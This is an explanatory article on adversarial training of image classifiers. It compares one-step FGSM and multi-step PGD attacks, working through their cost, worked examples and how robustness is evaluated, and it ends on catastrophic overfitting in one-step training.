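# Mixing one-step (FGSM) and multi-step (PGD) attacks in adversarial training

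## What are FGSM and PGD, and how does adversarial training use them?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine learning model, most often an image classifier, resistant to inputs altered to fool it. At every training step, an algorithm alters the training images to raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered images. The two most common algorithms are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM changes the image in one large step. PGD takes several small steps and usually finds a more damaging change, but it needs several times as much computation. Mixed schedules use FGSM for some epochs (passes through the training data), batches or images and PGD for the rest.

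Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that image classifiers, including the best of the time, misclassify images that look identical to ones they classify correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. A linear model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m, shifting every input number by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. This increase grows with n even though each number moves by only ε, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers.

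The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it is usually 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. Such a limit is convenient for benchmarking, but Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that real attackers would probably use changes that no such limit describes well.

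### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of them in absolute size. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation the trainer looks for weights that keep the average loss low even under these worst-case perturbations.

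The inner problem can be solved exactly only for very small networks, so adversarial training uses an attack algorithm to approximate the solution. For each batch, the attack computes a δ for each image while the weights are held fixed. The trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, as in ordinary training.

It isn't obvious that this works, because the worst δ changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem partly justifies it: for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact worst δ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, because common layers have kinks and every practical attack only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments to fill this gap, and saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. FGSM and PGD differ in how closely they approximate the maximum,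 and training can go wrong when the approximation is too rough.

### One large step or several small ones

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss. It keeps only the sign and moves every value by the whole budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This would be the exact solution of the inner problem if the loss were linear in the image, and it is exact for logistic regression. For deep networks it is an approximation, but still an effective attack. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and made a network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images. They then trained a network of the same kind on a loss that weighted clean images and their FGSM versions equally, and the error on FGSM examples fell to 17.9%. This was the first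 practical form of adversarial training. Szegedy's group had already trained on adversarial examples, but their attack needed a slow optimisation for every image.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which applies the FGSM rule many times with a small step and clips the result after each step so that no pixel value changes by more than the budget allows. Each step changed pixel values by 1, and a budget of 8 meant ten steps. At moderate budgets, the attack was more damaging than FGSM, but at first it did not prove useful for training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported no benefit from training on iterated examples on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

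Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work a year later on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with high-capacity networks and an attack that began at a random point inside the budget. That attack is PGD. Written PGD-K for K steps, it runs as follows:

δ₀ = a random point with every entry between −ε and ε

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)), −ε, ε ), for t = 0, …, K − 1

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the "projection" in PGD's name is the clipping, which moves any entry that exceeds the budget back to its limit. Implementations also keep pixel values within their valid range. For CIFAR-10, the group used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can change direction as the slope of the loss changes, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point.

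Random-start FGSM lies between the two. It borrows PGD's random beginning and then takes a single step:

δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε )

Florian Tramèr and colleagues proposed a more restricted version in 2017. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, drew the start from the whole budget and set α to 1.25ε, which is 10 when ε is 8. If the gradient for a pixel value is positive, a start at −8 ends at 2, and any start above −2 is clipped to 8. About five-eighths of the values end on the edge of the budget and the rest are spread inside it, whereas plain FGSM puts every value with a nonzero gradient on the edge. Papers call this attack FGSM-RS, R+FGSM or Fast-AT.

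Under a per-pixel limit, the standard version of PGD uses the sign of the gradient at every step, as Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. FGSM also uses the sign, whereas the general form of PGD adds a multiple of the gradient itself. If K is 1, the attack starts from zero and α equals ε, the standard PGD rule becomes FGSM. In practice, FGSM takes one large step, while PGD takes several small ones and projects after each. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss; it descends only on the loss with its sign reversed.

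### What each step costs

Nearly all the computing time goes into forward-backward passes, in which the network processes a batch and then propagates gradients back through its layers. Ordinary training uses one pass per batch to update the weights. Adversarial training adds one pass for each attack step, because each step requires a new gradient. Training with a K-step attack therefore uses K + 1 passes per batch, which is 2 for FGSM, with or without the random start, and 11 for PGD-10.

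Timings by Wong and colleagues fit this rule closely. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 13.08 seconds with "free" adversarial training, which uses a single pass to compute both the perturbation and the weight update. An epoch took 25.36 seconds with random-start FGSM and 104.94 with PGD-7, or 1.9 and 8.0 times as long as the free scheme, where the rule predicts 2 and 8. Some papers leave out the final pass. Kannan and colleagues, for instance, estimate adversarial training time as ordinary training time multiplied by the number of steps. Leaving out the pass hardly changes the estimate for ten steps, but halves it for FGSM.

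By the same arithmetic, 100 epochs of FGSM training take as much computation as 200 ordinary epochs, 100 epochs of PGD-10 take as much as 1,100, and 100 epochs split evenly between the two take as much as 650. Running time also depends on the hardware, the number of steps and whatever else the method computes. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs in 1,902 seconds with random-start FGSM and 6,954 seconds with PGD.

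### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and it means little unless the attack is named. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained on PGD-7. It classified 87.3% of images correctly without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

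These numbers differ because an attack can miss perturbations that a stronger attack would find. Finding a perturbation that causes an error proves the model is vulnerable, but failing to find one doesn't prove it is robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

Testing with the training attack creates a second problem, since the model may have learned patterns specific to that attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on one-step attacks and tested it at a budget of 16. It kept 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack, almost as much as on clean images, but only 1.5% against the iterated version, compared with 0.7% for a model with no adversarial training. They also saw models do better on FGSM examples than on clean ones, which they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute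 its step, and the resulting pattern is simple and predictable, so a model can learn to infer the label from it. They therefore advised against testing with FGSM. Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness during one-step training, also goes undetected if the only test is the training attack.

A common stronger test is PGD-50 with ten restarts, which runs fifty steps from each of ten random starting points and counts an image as correctly classified only if all ten runs fail. Wong and colleagues used it on models trained with a single-step attack, as did Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*. There was some reason to trust PGD as a test, because Mądry and colleagues had restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on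 gradients would do significantly better.

Croce and Hein showed that PGD can still fail badly on some models. PGD usually keeps its step size fixed, which can leave it stuck at a poor maximum no matter how many steps it takes. It also usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a model is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist but following the gradients no longer finds them.

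Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size when progress stalls; one uses cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. The last, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone and 0.00% under the full set. PGD-trained models lost far less accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, for example, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

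The attack used for evaluation can also change which method ranks higher. In Pan and Yao's comparison, a one-step method named SSAT reached 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50, about five points above plain PGD training, but 38.33% under AutoAttack, six points below it. A claim that a low-compute or mixed method matches PGD training is therefore only as reliable as the attack used to test it. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for their defence, compared with 1.5% for earlier methods, but their attacks took at most ten steps. Two years later, Wong and colleagues listed the defence among those that stronger attacks had defeated.

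### Averaging, stopping and learning rates

A few training choices unrelated to the attack change robust accuracy by several points, enough to obscure the difference between two schedules.

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the model's weights during training and uses it as the final model. Pan and Yao used a decay of 0.9995, so each update adds 0.05% of the current weights to 99.95% of the old average, and the average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates. In their tests, weight averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. It added about 1% to the training time.

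Early stopping means keeping the model from the epoch where it did best on held-out data, instead of the last epoch. It matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training because of robust overfitting, a slow decline in test robustness late in multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with PGD and measured 56.8% robust accuracy at its best epoch and 48.6% at the end. The best figure is slightly inflated because they picked the epoch by its test score. Using a separate validation set to pick the epoch avoids this.

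The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. A step-wise (or piecewise) schedule holds it constant and then cuts it sharply at chosen epochs. For PGD training, Li and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten at epochs 50 and 75 of 100. A cyclic schedule raises the rate steadily from zero to a peak and then lowers it again. For one-step training, Li and colleagues used a 30-epoch cycle that peaked at 0.2 after the twelfth epoch. Cyclic schedules can bring a CIFAR-10 model to good accuracy in tens of epochs where older methods took hundreds, which is partly why modern one-step training is fast. They may also reduce robustness somewhat. When Rice and colleagues compared schedules for PGD training, the step-wise schedule reached a higher robust accuracy just after its first cut than any of the smoother schedules reached at any point.

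## What do the sign, the repeated steps and the projection each contribute?

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, while PGD also uses repeated short steps and clipping. A loss with two inputs is enough to show what each part adds, and experiments on image classifiers show the same effects.

### Why the sign gives the best move on a linear loss

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. If the loss is linear, a perturbation δ raises it by exactly

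g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The budget keeps each δᵢ between −ε and ε but sets no limit on their total, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by setting δᵢ to ε if gᵢ is positive and to −ε if it is negative. Adding up the terms gives

largest gain = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁, at δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the FGSM step, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A pixel value with a tiny gradient should still move by the whole budget, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If the limit were on the overall length of the perturbation, moving one value further would reduce how far the others could move, and the best direction would be the gradient itself.

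Now take a loss with two inputs, a and b:

L(a, b) = 3a − b − 2.5a²

The budget is 1 and the attack starts at (0, 0). The gradient at (a, b) is (3 − 5a, −1), so at the start it is (3, −1). FGSM moves to (1, −1). If the loss were linear with this gradient, that move would raise it by 3 + 1 = 4. Scaling the raw gradient until its larger entry reaches the limit would instead give (1, −⅓) and a predicted rise of 3⅓.

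The actual loss at (1, −1) is 1.5. The term −2.5a² makes the slope in a fall from 3 at the start to zero at a = 0.6 and to −2 at a = 1. FGSM uses only the slope at the start, so it overshoots the peak. The loss is linear in b, so moving b all the way to −1 is correct.

For a general smooth loss, the gain from an FGSM step is approximately

ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs

where s is sign(g) and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. In the example the formula is exact and gives 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The linear term grows with ε and the curvature term with ε², so curvature matters less when the budget is small. With a budget of 0.5, FGSM would reach (0.5, −0.5) and a loss of 1.375, the true maximum within that budget. For this loss, FGSM is exact at every budget up to 0.6.

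One remedy for overshooting is a shorter step. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derived the best length for a step along the sign when the loss curves downwards in that direction:

α* = ‖g‖₁ / (−sᵀHs)

If the loss curves upwards instead, the longest permitted step is best. Computing H for a neural network takes too much computation, but the gradient g′ after a trial step of length α provides the same information, and the formula becomes α* = α / (1 − s·g′/‖g‖₁). In the example, the gradient after the full FGSM step is (−2, −1), so s·g′ is −1 and α* is 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. A step of that length reaches (0.8, −0.8), where the loss is 1.6. This is higher than the 1.5 after the full step but well below the maximum of 1.9 at (0.6, −1). A single sign step can't reach that maximum because it moves both inputs by the same distance, and a needs to move 0.6 while b needs to move 1.

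### What repeated steps add

Replacing the single step of 1 with sign steps of 0.25 gives the following path.

| Step | Point (a, b) | Gradient at that point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (3, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, −0.25) | (1.75, −1) | 0.844 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −1) | 1.375 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.75) | (−0.75, −1) | 1.594 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) | 1.875 |
| 5 | (0.75, −1) | (−0.75, −1) | 1.844 |

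The third step moves a past 0.6, the value where the loss peaks along a. The gradient in a then turns negative, so the fourth step moves a back while b continues to −1. After four steps the loss is 1.875, or 99% of the maximum, compared with 79% for FGSM.

The four short steps cover the same total distance as the single long one. If neither gradient entry had changed sign, they would have ended at (1, −1), where FGSM ends. All of the improvement comes from recomputing the gradient and finding that its sign in a has changed. How much repetition helps therefore depends on how much the gradient's direction changes within the budget. Teymourian and colleagues likewise note that when the two gradients in two-step PGD are closely aligned, a single step would produce nearly the same perturbation.

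On image classifiers, the first few steps of PGD cause most of the drop in accuracy. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 65.51% after one step of PGD, 46.74% after three and 43.19% after seven. The second and third steps together therefore lowered accuracy by almost 19 points, while the next four lowered it by less than 4 points. The one-step figure is not a fair measure of FGSM, because the researchers had tuned the step size for PGD and started from a random point.

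Additional steps have less and less effect after that. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, attacked a larger CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group and measured 47.04% accuracy after 20 steps and 45.29% after 100, so five times the computation lowered accuracy by less than two points. Ten separate 20-step attacks from different random starts gave 45.21%, about the same as one 100-step attack, but took up to twice the computation.

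Individual images and models differ widely from these averages. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracks the step at which each correctly classified image first fails during a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1. For a model trained only on clean images, the failures cluster at the first step. For a model trained adversarially at a budget of 0.1, some images fail early and others only after many steps. A model trained at 0.2 classifies many of the images correctly through all 20 steps. Extra steps therefore make little difference against an undefended model and more difference against an adversarially trained one.

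Even on robust models, though, most attacks that succeed do so quickly. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on twelve adversarially robust models. Among the images on which the attack succeeded, the median number of steps to the first error was two or three for every model. The first error is what matters in a test, but the attack in adversarial training is meant to maximize the loss, which can keep rising after the model has misclassified the image.

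### What the projection adds

The first four steps of the example stay within the budget, so the projection changes nothing until the fifth. At (0.5, −1) the gradient is (0.5, −1), and a step of 0.25 leads to (0.75, −1.25). The loss there is 2.094, higher than any loss within the budget, but b has exceeded its limit. Clipping returns b to −1 and leaves a at 0.75.

The budget applies to each pixel value separately, so clipping each value to its own limits also gives the nearest permitted point. A value that has reached its limit can stay there while the others keep moving, which is useful when some gradients point steadily outwards, like the one in b, and others change direction, like the one in a.

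The projection also lets an attack take steps whose combined length, Kα, exceeds the budget ε. An attack with a random start needs this extra length because a pixel's perturbation may start at −ε and have to travel 2ε to reach ε. To be able to reach either edge from any start, the attack needs Kα ≥ 2ε. Without the projection, perturbations that started closer to the edge would overshoot it.

Clipping combined with steps of fixed length can also keep the attack from settling on the best point. In the example, the fifth step lowers the loss from 1.875 to 1.844, the sixth returns to (0.5, −1), and the seventh goes back to (0.75, −1). The attack alternates between these two points forever because the best value of a lies between them and steps of 0.25 jump over it.

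Doldo and colleagues found that PGD often enters a cycle in real attacks. Once it returns to a perturbation it has already visited, every later step repeats an earlier one. Stopping at the first repeat therefore gave exactly the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 steps. It saved between 42% and 96% of the steps on ten of the twelve models and less than 2% on the other two. Many cycles alternated between two points on the edge of the budget, and some were longer. Cycles can take a long time to form. On one CIFAR-10 image, a two-point cycle began only after 845 steps. Training attacks of seven or ten steps will usually end before a cycle forms, but individual pixel values can still jump back and forth over a peak in the loss.

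Shorter steps reduce the problem. Halving the step at (0.5, −1) takes the example to (0.625, −1) and a loss of 1.898. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD also shorten their steps. Chiang and colleagues used random steps, drawing a separate length between zero and twice the usual size for each pixel value. With 20 steps, this lowered the accuracy of the network from Mądry's group to 45.92%, about a percentage point lower than with ordinary PGD. With 100 steps, the advantage shrank to 0.09 points.

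Attacks with a fixed step size can be stronger than attacks that vary it. On five of seven CIFAR models, Doldo and colleagues measured lower robust accuracy with fixed steps than with Auto-PGD, the variable-step attack in AutoAttack. They ran only the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, with its existing settings, so the comparison does not show that fixed steps beat the full AutoAttack.

### Measuring how close an attack is to a maximum

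The loss alone does not show how well an attack has done, because the highest reachable loss differs from image to image. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a score with a fixed reference point, the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For a perturbation δ with gradient g at the perturbed image, it is

FOSC = max over ‖δ′‖∞ ≤ ε of g · (δ′ − δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − g · δ

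The FOSC score is how much further the attack could raise the loss if the loss were linear from the current point onwards. By the sign-step derivation, the largest value of g · δ′ for any permitted δ′ is ε‖g‖₁, and the formula subtracts g · δ, the value for the current perturbation. The score is never negative, and a lower score means the attack is closer to a stationary point, where no small permitted move raises the loss to first order.

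| Point | Gradient g | ε‖g‖₁ | g · δ | FOSC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, (1, −1) | (−2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Four sign steps, (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.875 |
| Maximum, (0.6, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |

At the maximum, a has zero gradient and b is at the limit its gradient points towards, so no allowed change to either can raise the loss. FOSC is also 4 at the start, so FGSM raises the loss by 1.5 without lowering FOSC, because it replaces a large error in one direction with a large error in the other.

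When the loss curves downwards everywhere in the budget, as in the example, FOSC is an upper bound on the loss the attacker has missed. FGSM misses only 0.4 here, a tenth of its FOSC score. A neural network's loss is not guaranteed to curve this way, so the bound may not hold, and a score of zero can mark a poor local maximum or even a minimum. The score also shrinks with the gradient, so gradient masking can bring it near zero even when the attack has failed.

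In ordinary adversarial training, FOSC does track attack strength. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, attacked the test images in the same way and sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC. Across the groups, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. When they followed 20 individual images through the attack, FOSC fell towards zero for all of them, but the loss levelled off at widely different values. They later used FOSC to schedule weaker and stronger attacks during training.

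### How long and how many should the steps be?

To find out how the attack's settings affect the trained model, Wang, Ma and colleagues first trained models on 20-step attacks with step sizes from ε down to ε/8. They tested each model against PGD attacks with the same range of step sizes. Training with ε/2 or ε/4 gave the best robustness against all of these attacks, and ε/8 gave the worst. The better settings also produced training examples with FOSC closer to zero, although the distribution of losses on the training examples was almost the same across settings.

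The two-input loss shows how steps can be too long or too short. With steps of the full budget, the attack alternates between (1, −1) and (0, −1). After 20 steps it ends at (0, −1) with a loss of 1, lower than FGSM reached in one step. Four steps of 0.125 only reach (0.5, −0.5), where the loss of 1.375 is also lower than FGSM's. Steps of ε/8 did worst in the experiment, but short distance cannot be the whole reason, because 20 of them cover 2.5ε, enough to cross the budget from edge to edge. Pixel values whose gradients keep changing sign do waste part of that distance.

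The group then fixed the step length at ε/6 and varied the number of steps from 10 to 40. The trained models had very similar robustness, so training gains little from steps beyond about ten at this length. Twelve steps of ε/6 cover 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so a pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign can reach the edge of that range from any start. Ten steps already cover most of that distance. The experiment did not include attacks of only a few steps, which matter most for saving computation.

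Choosing the length of each step more carefully can improve training without adding steps. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) trained on MNIST with a ten-step attack that searched for a suitable length at every step, starting with a long candidate and halving it until the loss rose by enough. This increased accuracy under ordinary PGD from 87.33%, for a model trained with ordinary PGD, to 88.71%. The search also found more damaging perturbations than ordinary PGD, lowering the ordinary PGD-trained model's accuracy from 87.33% to 86.09%. However, every trial length requires another evaluation of the loss, and Xiong and Hsieh judged that the method takes too much computation for regular training.

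### Sign steps compared with raw gradients

The sign derivation holds for a single step on a linear loss, so it doesn't show that a multi-step attack should discard the size of the gradient. In the two-input example, the raw gradient works better. Four steps of 0.25 times the gradient take a through 0.75, 0.5625, 0.609 and 0.598 while b moves steadily to −1, and the final loss is within 0.0001 of the maximum. As a approaches the value that maximizes the loss, its gradient shrinks and so do its steps, whereas sign steps stay the same length and jump over that value.

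The raw steps succeed here because the loss has a convenient scale. If the loss were a hundred times smaller, the same four raw steps would end near (0.03, −0.01), while sign steps would follow the same path as before. Gradients with respect to image pixels are usually very small, and Yang and colleagues had to search over multipliers from 1 to at least 30,000 for raw steps, but only between 0.2ε and 2ε for sign steps.

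They compared sign PGD with a version that adds the raw gradient and clips after every step. On the robust ResNet-18, with separately tuned step sizes and a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| After step | Accuracy, sign | Accuracy, raw | Values at the limit, sign | Values at the limit, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.51% | 58.74% | 31.7% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 46.74% | 46.70% | 74.5% | 47.8% |
| 4 | 44.89% | 45.58% | 78.1% | 52.2% |
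| 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 86.9% | 59.1% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The raw version was stronger than the sign version after one step, equally strong after three and weaker from the fourth onwards. The sign version started at a random point and the raw version at the original image, which may explain part of the early difference. The starting point explains little of the final difference, because changing it altered either attack's seven-step result by less than 0.2 points.

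Yang and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier raw-gradient attacks partly to clipping. If a value has a strong outward gradient for several steps, clipping keeps it at the limit and discards the excess, so the strength of those gradients has no effect on later steps. A single weak inward gradient then moves the value off the limit, even though most of the gradients pointed outwards. Meanwhile, many values with small gradients hardly move from zero. Sign steps don't depend on gradient size, so they lose less to clipping and bring far more values to the limit.

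The group's alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a running sum that may exceed the budget. It clips a copy of the sum to compute each gradient, adds the raw gradient to the unclipped sum, and clips the result only at the end:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + α ∇ₓL(θ, x + clip(uₜ, −ε, ε), y)

A value far outside the limit now needs several inward gradients before its clipped copy moves. On the same ResNet-18, this attack lowered accuracy to 42.88% after seven steps, slightly lower than sign PGD did, although only 70.6% of values were at the limit. Reaching the limit therefore helps, but the share of values there is not a complete measure of attack strength.

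The researchers also support their account with a theorem for a small network with one hidden layer. It puts an upper bound on the gain from a step, and the bound grows with the size of the change in the perturbation. Such a bound cannot show that larger changes produce larger gains. In their measurements, sign steps changed the perturbation more than raw steps only during the first three steps. From the fourth step on, raw steps changed it more on average, and this was when the raw version fell behind. The share of values at the limit fits the results better than the size of each change.

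A separate test used 5, 10 and 20 steps with the budget doubled to 16/255. RGD was stronger than sign PGD with few steps, but the difference narrowed as steps were added. Ordinary PGD with raw gradients, which clips at every step, was weaker than both and improved little with more steps. At a budget of 4/255, all three attacks were about equally strong.

The ranking also varied between models. Across 19 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all with seven steps, ordinary raw-gradient PGD beat sign PGD in four, by at most half a point. At worst, it trailed by 4.9 points. RGD matched or beat sign PGD in all 19, but never by more than 1.2 points. The sign is therefore a good practical choice for a seven-step attack, though a careful raw-gradient method can do slightly better.

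The reported difference was much larger in training. A residual network trained with five steps of RGD reached 44.67% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 29.32% for five steps of sign PGD, though clean accuracy fell from 84.41% to 76.35%. It is hard to credit the whole improvement to the raw gradient, because the sign baseline looks unusually weak. Teymourian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only two sign steps and obtained 46.70% under a PGD-10 attack, although the networks and training recipes differ.

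### What more steps buy in training

The most direct way to test the effect of step count is to train the same network with different numbers of attack steps, keeping the number constant throughout each run. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) does this as a baseline for its own mixed schedule. It trains a PreActResNet-18, a common network of moderate size, for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a cyclic learning rate. PGD-2 training took 179 minutes and reached 87.72% clean accuracy and 41.87% under AutoAttack. PGD-7 took 464 minutes and reached 84.76% and 46.88%. The five extra steps therefore raised robust accuracy by 5.0 points, lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points and made training 2.6 times as long. That is close to the 2.7 expected from the number of forward-backward passes per weight update, which is eight for PGD-7 and three for PGD-2.

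In a newer study with more datasets, Teymourian and colleagues compared PGD-2 with PGD-10, averaging three runs of each. Two of the datasets, PathMNIST and TissueMNIST, contain medical images. For both studies, the table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy for a PreActResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Study | PGD-2 | More steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wang, Song and colleagues | 87.72% / 41.87% | PGD-7: 84.76% / 46.88% |
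| CIFAR-100 | Wang, Song and colleagues | 62.14% / 20.40% | PGD-7: 58.88% / 23.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Teymourian and colleagues | 83.78% / 42.30% | PGD-10: 79.37% / 46.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Teymourian and colleagues | 58.65% / 20.72% | PGD-10: 53.57% / 22.88% |
| PathMNIST | Teymourian and colleagues | 83.49% / 40.84% | PGD-10: 77.62% / 50.70% |
| TissueMNIST | Teymourian and colleagues | 59.40% / 46.75% | PGD-10: 57.75% / 48.56% |

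In all 15 combinations of dataset and network for which Teymourian and colleagues report both attacks, PGD-10 training gave higher AutoAttack accuracy and lower clean accuracy than training with the other attack. The gain in AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 1.3 points on TissueMNIST to 10.8 on PathMNIST. On CIFAR-100, the eight extra steps raised it by between two and three points but lowered clean accuracy by about five, a much worse trade-off than on PathMNIST.

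These comparisons change both the number of gradients and the total distance the attack can move. Teymourian and colleagues used steps of 4/255 for PGD-2 and 2/255 for PGD-10, which gives total distances of ε and 2.5ε. From a random start, if the gradient signs stay the same, PGD-2 can move only half of the pixel values to the edge of the allowed range, while PGD-10 can move all of them. Some of PGD-10's extra robustness, and some of its loss in clean accuracy, may therefore come from larger perturbations rather than better-chosen directions.

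Comparing random-start FGSM with PGD-2 gives a partial check on what the second gradient contributes. Random-start FGSM takes about five-eighths of the perturbation values to the edge of the allowed range, slightly more than PGD-2 does. One-step training can collapse, but none of the three CIFAR-10 runs on the PreActResNet-18 did, and they averaged 42.48% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.30% for PGD-2. On a small vision transformer, both methods reached 22.21% in a single run each. The second gradient added no measurable robustness in these cases, although PGD-2 kept one to three points more clean accuracy.

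*TAET* (2025) reports a test of 5 to 40 training steps on a long-tailed dataset, where some classes have far more images than others. Robustness peaked at 30 steps, so going beyond 10 brought some benefit, unlike in the experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues. An epoch took 54 seconds with 5 steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40, and the researchers considered 10 steps the best compromise.

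The learning-rate schedule can matter as much as the number of steps. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a step-wise learning rate, instead of 60 epochs with a cyclic one, it reached only 37.89% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 1,565 minutes. That was four points lower than PGD-2 with the cyclic schedule, and training took almost nine times as long. Robust overfitting during the long run is a likely cause. Weight averaging, which helped PGD training on CIFAR-10, also raised its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 21.44% to 26.90% in Pan and Yao's tests. Neither study in the table gained as much on CIFAR-100 by adding attack steps.

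## Why does training on one-step attacks alone collapse?

Random-start FGSM can train a model about as robust as one trained with PGD-2, but only if the run stays stable. In many runs, robustness to multi-step attacks vanishes within a single epoch, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The model overfits to the FGSM attack rather than to its training images, so it resists FGSM better than before but fails under PGD even on the images it was trained on.

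Whether a run collapses depends on small details of the attack step. Wong and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested it using PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| One-step attack in training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, step of 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
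| Random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 70.93% | 40.38% |

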